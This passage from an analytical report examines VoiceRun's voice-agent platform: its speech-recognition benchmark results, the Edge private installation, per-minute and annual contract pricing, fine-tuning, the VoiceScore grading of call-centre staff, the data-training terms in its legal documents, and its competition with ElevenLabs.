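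Hugging Face had already added private recordings in May to make such tuning harder. The recordings cover read and spontaneous speech in Australian, British, Canadian, Indian and American accents. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the company's staff run the private test after a developer submits a model. VoiceRun could not run that test itself, so its August result covers only the public sets.

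The implied 15th place applies only to the August entries, and the leaderboard has changed since then. In November it added recordings of Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). On 2 December it added Voice Code Bench, a test that comes closer to what a voice agent needs. The test has 300 recordings with 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*). The score is the share of those values that someone could recover from the transcript.

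OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Parakeet therefore lost about 126 more values, a difference that barely showed in WER. For a restaurant taking names and phone numbers, the share of values preserved would be a better guide than the 5.01%.

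## Private installation, prices and larger contracts by late 2026

While VoiceRun was adding its own STT model, it also began selling VoiceRun Edge, which runs the entire platform outside VoiceRun's cloud, in the customer's own Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure account or private data centre. VoiceRun had listed Edge among its services by 31 August 2026.

### What VoiceRun Edge installs

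A bank that uses Edge keeps its agents and recordings on machines it controls. VoiceRun supplies and updates the software. The bank decides who can access the system, which outside providers the system may call and how long to keep the data. The bank's programmers still write Python and use the same command-line tool, but they connect through a private tunnel.

| Part | Where it runs with Edge | What can still leave the bank |
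|---|---|---|
| Handlers, releases and console | The bank's network | Requests to any outside system the code calls |
| STT, LLM and TTS | The bank's machines, outside providers, or a mix | Audio or text for every outside model |
| Recordings, transcripts and logs | The bank's storage and database | Whatever an outside model needs to grade a call |
| Phone connection | Software in the bank's network | The call itself, which reaches the public through a carrier |

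VoiceRun promises that "normal agent operation does not depend on the VoiceRun cloud", so an outage there should not stop the bank's calls.

Privacy depends most on the choice of models. If a bank runs STT and TTS itself but uses an outside LLM, the caller's audio stays within the bank, but her words, including any account number she reads out, go to the LLM provider as text. VoiceRun's default judge for grading is also an OpenAI model, so a bank that kept it would send transcripts to OpenAI even if every model used on the call ran locally.

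VoiceRun advertises a "one-click" installation, but a private data centre must already have the graphics processors that local models need. Deepgram tells customers who host its voice agent themselves to first set up a cluster of servers with these processors.

The January launch release already offered installation in a VPC or on a customer's own machines, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers could restrict agents to an approved list of models. Edge turns that offer into a standard package that includes the console, releases and evaluations, with the option of local models at every step.

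Competitors offer private installation too. ElevenLabs' *Enterprise voice AI, deployed locally* describes versions for a customer's own servers and for devices that work offline. Deepgram (2026) released an update of its self-hosted software on 20 October. Telnyx's similarly named Edge Compute does the opposite, running the customer's code on infrastructure that Telnyx owns.

### What a minute costs

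For developers who use its cloud, VoiceRun has a calculator that adds up the price of a minute. Its example comes to $0.0697. LiveKit publishes prices for most of the same parts:

| Part | VoiceRun, per minute | LiveKit, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Audio runtime, which carries the sound | $0.0200 | No separate charge on phone calls |
| Agent runtime, which runs the customer's code | $0.0100 | $0.0100 |
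| STT (Deepgram Nova-3) | $0.0048 | $0.0048 |
| LLM (Claude Haiku 4.5) | $0.0187 | $0.0187 (assumed) |
| TTS (OpenAI GPT-4o Mini TTS) | $0.0037 | $0.0037 (assumed) |
| US local phone line | $0.0125 | $0.0100 |
| Total | $0.0697 | $0.0472 |
| Total with recording and logs | $0.0697 plus storage | $0.0572 |

LiveKit doesn't list this LLM or TTS model, but customers can connect outside models and pay the provider, so the table assumes the same cost for both models. LiveKit's plans with paid usage also start at $50 a month, which includes the first 5,000 agent minutes.

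VoiceRun therefore costs 1.25 to 2.25 cents a minute more than LiveKit, mostly because of the audio runtime. The choice of models does not affect the gap. LiveKit's own example, which uses a much cheaper LLM and a more expensive voice, costs $0.0412 a minute on LiveKit and would cost $0.0637 at VoiceRun's rates.

VoiceRun's storage charge of $0.025 per gibibyte a month hardly changes the comparison. A minute of telephone audio takes up about 480,000 bytes in each direction, so storing both sides of a million minutes of calls would cost about $22 a month.

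Some competitors charge a single rate for the whole chain. SpeechifyAI's *Voice agent pricing* lists a Pro plan rate of $0.07 a minute that includes the LLM, STT, TTS and telephony, nearly the same as the total in VoiceRun's example. Agora charges $0.10 with selected models included, and Fish Audio uses $0.035 in its examples, with a surcharge for premium models. Bundles are easier to budget for, but their value depends on which models they include.

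VoiceRun's own charges have risen since around June, when it advertised the audio runtime at $0.015 a minute and called it the platform fee. The audio runtime now costs $0.020 a minute, a third more. The June description doesn't list a separate charge for the agent runtime. If that charge is new, VoiceRun's share has doubled from 1.5 to 3 cents a minute.

VoiceRun also advertises an average saving of 3.5 cents a minute for developers who move from Retell or Vapi. Applied to VoiceRun's own example, that implies an earlier bill of about 10.5 cents a minute. The company doesn't say how many developers the average covers or which models they used before and after, so the claim is hard to check.

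Building an agent on VoiceRun is free, apart from the cost of the developer's own coding agent. For evaluations, VoiceRun adds 25% to the price of the LLM's tokens. For simulated calls, it adds 25% to the price of the speech-to-speech model that plays the caller, and the customer also pays for its own agent.

The 299 straight passes needed to show a failure rate below 1% would cost about $45. This assumes that each call lasts two minutes, the agent costs $0.0572 a minute without the phone line, and the caller's model costs $0.0144 a minute before the 25% is added. The $0.0144 is LiveKit's estimate for one of Google's live voice models.

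### What the annual contracts include

Large companies pay by the year. VoiceRun's *Enterprise pricing* describes a trial and three levels of contract:

| Contract | Price | Intended volume | Where it can run | VoiceRun staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $25,000 for 12 weeks | Up to 250,000 minutes in total, included | Not specified | A solutions engineer |
| Commercial | $100,000 a year | About 200,000 minutes a month | VoiceRun's cloud | A solutions engineer until launch |
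| Enterprise | $500,000 a year | About a million minutes a month | Also the customer's VPC | A dedicated consultant, plus telephony and voice engineers |
| Transformation | $2 million a year | Millions of minutes a month | Also a private data centre, with no outside connection if required | A dedicated team |

The pilot costs 10 cents a minute if the customer uses every minute. The annual contracts are harder to work out. A Commercial customer has about 2.4 million minutes a year, so the fee divided by the minutes is 4.2 cents, but VoiceRun doesn't specify whether the fee covers usage, models or phone lines. The calculator's rates give three possible bills:

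| What the $100,000 covers | Yearly bill | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $100,000 | 4.2 cents |
| VoiceRun's staff and runtimes, with models and phone line extra | $195,000 | 8.1 cents |
| VoiceRun's staff and support, with all usage extra | $267,000 | 11.1 cents |

The lowest figure is unlikely because models and phone lines alone would cost about $95,000 at list prices, leaving VoiceRun less than $5,000 for its servers and engineers. That figure could work if VoiceRun used a much cheaper LLM or got large discounts from its providers. On its home page, VoiceRun describes contracts as "metered against transparent per-minute rates", which fits either of the higher figures. A buyer may want written confirmation of which figure applies.

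The Enterprise fee also works out at 4.2 cents a minute, as does the Transformation fee at four million minutes a month. Larger customers seem to get more staff and more control over where the software runs, but not a lower rate.

That makes private installation expensive for a smaller company. Edge has no separate published price, but installation in a customer's own cloud is listed only from the $500,000 level. An insurer with 200,000 minutes a month would pay 21 cents a minute at that level, before any extras. It would pay 83 cents a minute for a private data centre, which is priced at $2 million. VoiceRun fits each contract to the customer, so the insurer might negotiate a better price.

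#### The engineers' share

Consultants first help the customer choose the tasks and set the targets. VoiceRun's forward-deployed engineers then write the business rules, connect the agent to the customer's systems and design the conversation, and afterwards they keep the agent running. In *Production-grade voice agents your customers love*, VoiceRun promises a demo in 24 hours, a pilot in two weeks and regular service in eight weeks.

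All this work reduces VoiceRun's margins. If a pilot customer uses all 250,000 minutes, models and phone lines cost about $9,900 at list prices. Assuming again that an employee costs $250,000 a year, the remaining $15,100 of the pilot fee pays for about three weeks of one engineer's time and leaves nothing for servers. An engineer working full-time for the promised eight weeks would cost $38,000. VoiceRun also credits the pilot fee towards the first year, so it seems to treat pilots as a cost of winning larger contracts.

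Maintaining agents already in service may limit growth more than launching new ones. If each Commercial customer's agents take one day of an engineer's time a week, five customers need a full-time engineer, whose salary uses half of their combined $500,000 in fees. Two people working only for one Enterprise customer would use up that customer's whole fee.

Better coding agents could change these sums. The health diagnostics studio that used Claude Code built an agent for rescheduling appointments within hours, with little of an engineer's time. VoiceRun hasn't published how many hours its own staff spend on each customer, which would show whether the work is becoming cheaper.

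### From a foundry to a managed service

In January, VoiceRun presented itself as a foundry where developers and coding agents would build billions of voice agents. By November, its home page headline was "Autonomous Voice AI for Enterprise". VoiceRun now tells customers it will set up the system for them and that the system will then improve by itself.

The change was gradual. In mid-2026, VoiceRun still described its platform as one for programmers, and described software makers that would offer voice agents to their own customers as a main market. VoiceRun's *Built for Billions of Voice Agents* still used the foundry name in October and invited developers to edit the code of a pizza shop's agent and call it from their browsers. The company now pitches separately to developers and to managers of large call centres.

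A call centre manager can become a customer without a voice agent. The pilot can start with the human staff and their existing phone system, so VoiceRun has something to sell during the months a cautious bank may take to approve an agent.

#### The promise to open the developer programme

In January, developers had to apply for access, and the company expected to let anyone sign up by the end of 2026. The site still offered an "early access application" mid-year. By October, it showed developers a command for installing the tools, with no application step. The current quick start guide lists only a VoiceRun account, Python and the command-line tool as requirements.

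VoiceRun therefore seems to have kept the promise in practice, though it hadn't announced this by 29 November. The installation command is weak evidence, because the tool was already on Python's public index when access was restricted. The guides are better evidence. In an older version, users created an account on a signup page, and neither that version nor the current one includes an approval step.

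### Fine-tuning on a customer's calls

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. An insurer could use corrected transcripts to train an STT model to recognize the names of its policies, or good replies from past calls to train an LLM to follow its way of handling claims. VoiceRun also offers distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate the answers of a larger one. The small model is usually cheaper and faster.

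VoiceRun says a fine-tuned model must pass evaluations before release. These evaluations matter because training can improve one skill and damage another. For example, a model that has learned policy names might get worse at recognizing dates. The test calls must differ from the training calls, or the model could pass by memorizing the answers. The evaluations also depend on a judge that may approve a good share of bad calls.

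The potential saving from fine-tuning is limited. In the developer calculator's example, the LLM accounts for 27% of the cost of a minute, so even a free LLM would lower that cost only from 7.0 to 5.1 cents. Better accuracy on unusual names and terms is the stronger reason to fine-tune, but VoiceRun has published no before-and-after results for a customer.

VoiceRun also contradicts itself about who gets fine-tuning. On its home page, the company describes fine-tuning and adds, "This is how every VoiceRun deployment works," but on its price list, fine-tuning starts with the $500,000 contract.

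At its New York summit on 11 November, ElevenLabs announced that it will help businesses fine-tune its voice models and certain open-source LLMs "in the coming months", according to Murphy (2026) in *Building the interaction layer for AI*. Customers will choose the measure to improve, such as satisfaction scores, and work with ElevenLabs' researchers on data from their own live agents. VoiceRun had listed fine-tuning as a service ten weeks earlier, but its lead may not last because ElevenLabs makes its own voice models and has researchers who know them well.

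### Grading human staff with VoiceScore

VoiceRun described VoiceScore in August as a way to grade the calls that voice agents take, but by November it was selling the product mainly for grading people.

Call centres have traditionally checked only a small sample of calls. Vonage puts an acceptable share at 1% to 4%, which for many centres means four to eight calls per employee a month. VoiceScore grades all of them. VoiceRun's *Call center QA for the AI era* explains the process:

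1. The call centre's existing phone system delivers the recording after the call.
2. VoiceScore transcribes it, separates the speakers and analyses their emotions.
3. A judge grades the call against the customer's own criteria, quoting the transcript as evidence for each score.
4. The employee gets a coaching tip, and a serious failure can alert a supervisor.
5. Reviewers can change any score, and their corrections train a scoring model used only by that customer.

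In one example, an employee waives a late fee. The call scores 86, and the employee is advised to read the waived amount back to the customer next time. The advice is useful, and the employee can compare it with the transcript in seconds.

Grading every call also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Suppose an employee handles 400 good calls a month and the judge wrongly fails 5% of them. She gets 20 undeserved failures a month. A human reviewer with the same error rate who checked eight of her calls a month would give her one about every two and a half months. In a centre with 50 such employees, the judge would wrongly fail 1,000 calls a month.

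VoiceRun has a formal appeal process for disputed scores. An employee or supervisor contests the score, a supervisor reviews it, and the quality team makes the final ruling. This is better than a score that nobody can challenge, but appeals take employees' time, and employees may not want to argue with their supervisors. Few employees will contest a score that is too high, so appeals mostly correct scores that are too low. Unless reviewers also check a random sample of passes, the scoring model will learn mainly from false alarms.

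Alerts can depend on the percentage of negative sentiment in a call, but an employee may sound tense because she is ill or because the last caller shouted at her. The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A European call centre would therefore need to know whether VoiceScore analyses the employee's voice or only her words.

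VoiceRun says quality reviewers "get promoted, effectively", because they can spend their time on disputed scores and coaching instead of routine listening. It also advertises savings of up to 70% on the cost of quality checks. Much of that cost is presumably reviewers' wages, so a company could hardly save 70% while keeping them all at the same pay.

VoiceScore's price depends on the number of minutes graded, but VoiceRun doesn't publish a rate. CloudTalk's *AI Call Scoring Software That Scores 100% of Your Calls* lists a comparable add-on at $9 per user a month. That is about 0.14 cents a minute for an employee who spends five hours a day on calls, 21 days a month, which is a low price for VoiceRun to match. On 25 August, 3CLogic (2026) released a similar tool for scoring calls that AI agents take.

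### One record for the whole call

VoiceRun's Audio Control Plane sits between a company's phone numbers and whoever answers them, and carries the audio from the first ring until the caller hangs up. VoiceRun stores the recording, transcript, events and scores under one call ID, whether the caller spoke to an AI agent, an employee or both. With an ordinary voice agent, the record may end when the agent transfers the caller to a person.

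This would help a bank investigate a complaint. If an AI agent promised to waive a fee and the employee who took over refused, both halves of the conversation would be in the same record. The bank can keep its phone numbers and carrier contracts. It can also send a small share of calls to an AI agent and the rest to its staff, then compare the results.

The arrangement also makes the bank more dependent on VoiceRun. If the control plane failed, callers might not reach human staff either, unless the carrier had a backup route. The bank may also have to pay for minutes when no AI speaks. At the developer rate for the audio runtime, a ten-minute conversation with an employee would cost 20 cents, though VoiceRun doesn't specify whether that rate applies to such calls.

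### Who may train on the recordings

VoiceRun promises in its marketing that a customer's calls will never train models for anyone else. Its legal documents, both effective from 20 November 2025, set different defaults. Clause 6.4 of the *Terms of Service* (2025) rules out such training "if you have explicitly opted out", which implies that VoiceRun may otherwise do it. The *Privacy Policy* (2025) rules it out unless the customer has opted in or switched on a clearly labelled feature that needs it.

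The policy should prevail because the terms give it priority on privacy matters, but opting out in writing is still safer for a customer. Either way, VoiceRun may use anonymous measurements, such as error rates and call lengths, to improve its service.

The terms also bar customers from using transcripts, replies or audio that VoiceRun produced to train any "non-VoiceRun models" without written permission, even though customers own their transcripts. An insurer that left VoiceRun could take years of transcripts with it but, without that permission, couldn't train another company's voice agent on them. It could probably have the original recordings transcribed again, since VoiceRun didn't produce the callers' speech. The restriction fits poorly with the home page's promise that a customer's data becomes its own growing advantage.

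VoiceRun's customers must tell callers about recording and obtain any consent the law requires, and VoiceRun refers callers' deletion requests to the customer. VoiceRun stores transcripts, but it stores audio only if the customer turns on recording or if a feature or the law requires it. VoiceRun's policy has no rule for models already trained on a call that someone later asks to delete. It also predates VoiceScore's use on human staff and doesn't address employees whose calls the software grades.

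The standard terms limit VoiceRun's liability to the customer's fees for the previous twelve months or $10,000, whichever is more. A Commercial customer could recover up to about $100,000 after a leak of a year's recordings. The customer must cover VoiceRun, without limit, for claims about the customer's calls, including privacy claims. These terms make Edge more attractive to a bank that trusts its own security, although the bank then has to protect the recordings itself.

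### Customers and competitors

As of 29 November, Tivly, the insurance marketplace from the launch release, was the only customer VoiceRun had named in its announcements. The company had not announced a total call volume or further funding since January. Its newest product announcements were Edge and the STT Router. Most of its other announcements since the launch were buyers' guides in which VoiceRun compared itself with its competitors.

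ElevenLabs named Yahoo, Westgate and KPN as users of its agent platform in November. Apart from fine-tuning, it presented several features that would reduce the need for code. Murphy describes Memory, which lets an agent recognise a returning customer and recall that she prefers Spanish or can talk only after five o'clock. Routines handle tasks around a call, such as updating a customer's record or offering a cancelled appointment to the next person on a waiting list. ElevenLabs previewed the Interaction Engine, which manages turn-taking and can send simple requests to a cheap LLM and difficult ones to a stronger model.

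VoiceRun customers can build all of this, but their programmers have to write much of it. For example, the session data in a handler lasts for only one call, so a customer needs a separate database to remember a caller's preferences. If ElevenLabs covers more of these common needs with ready-made features, VoiceRun will depend more on customers with unusual needs.

ElevenLabs also announced a partner programme, which could let other firms do the kind of installation work that VoiceRun gives to its own engineers.

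VoiceRun invites companies to join enterprises that use its platform for "millions of conversations", but it doesn't name them or say over what period. The claim is plausible, since three customers that each used 200,000 minutes a month would have about 2.4 million conversations a year at three minutes a call.
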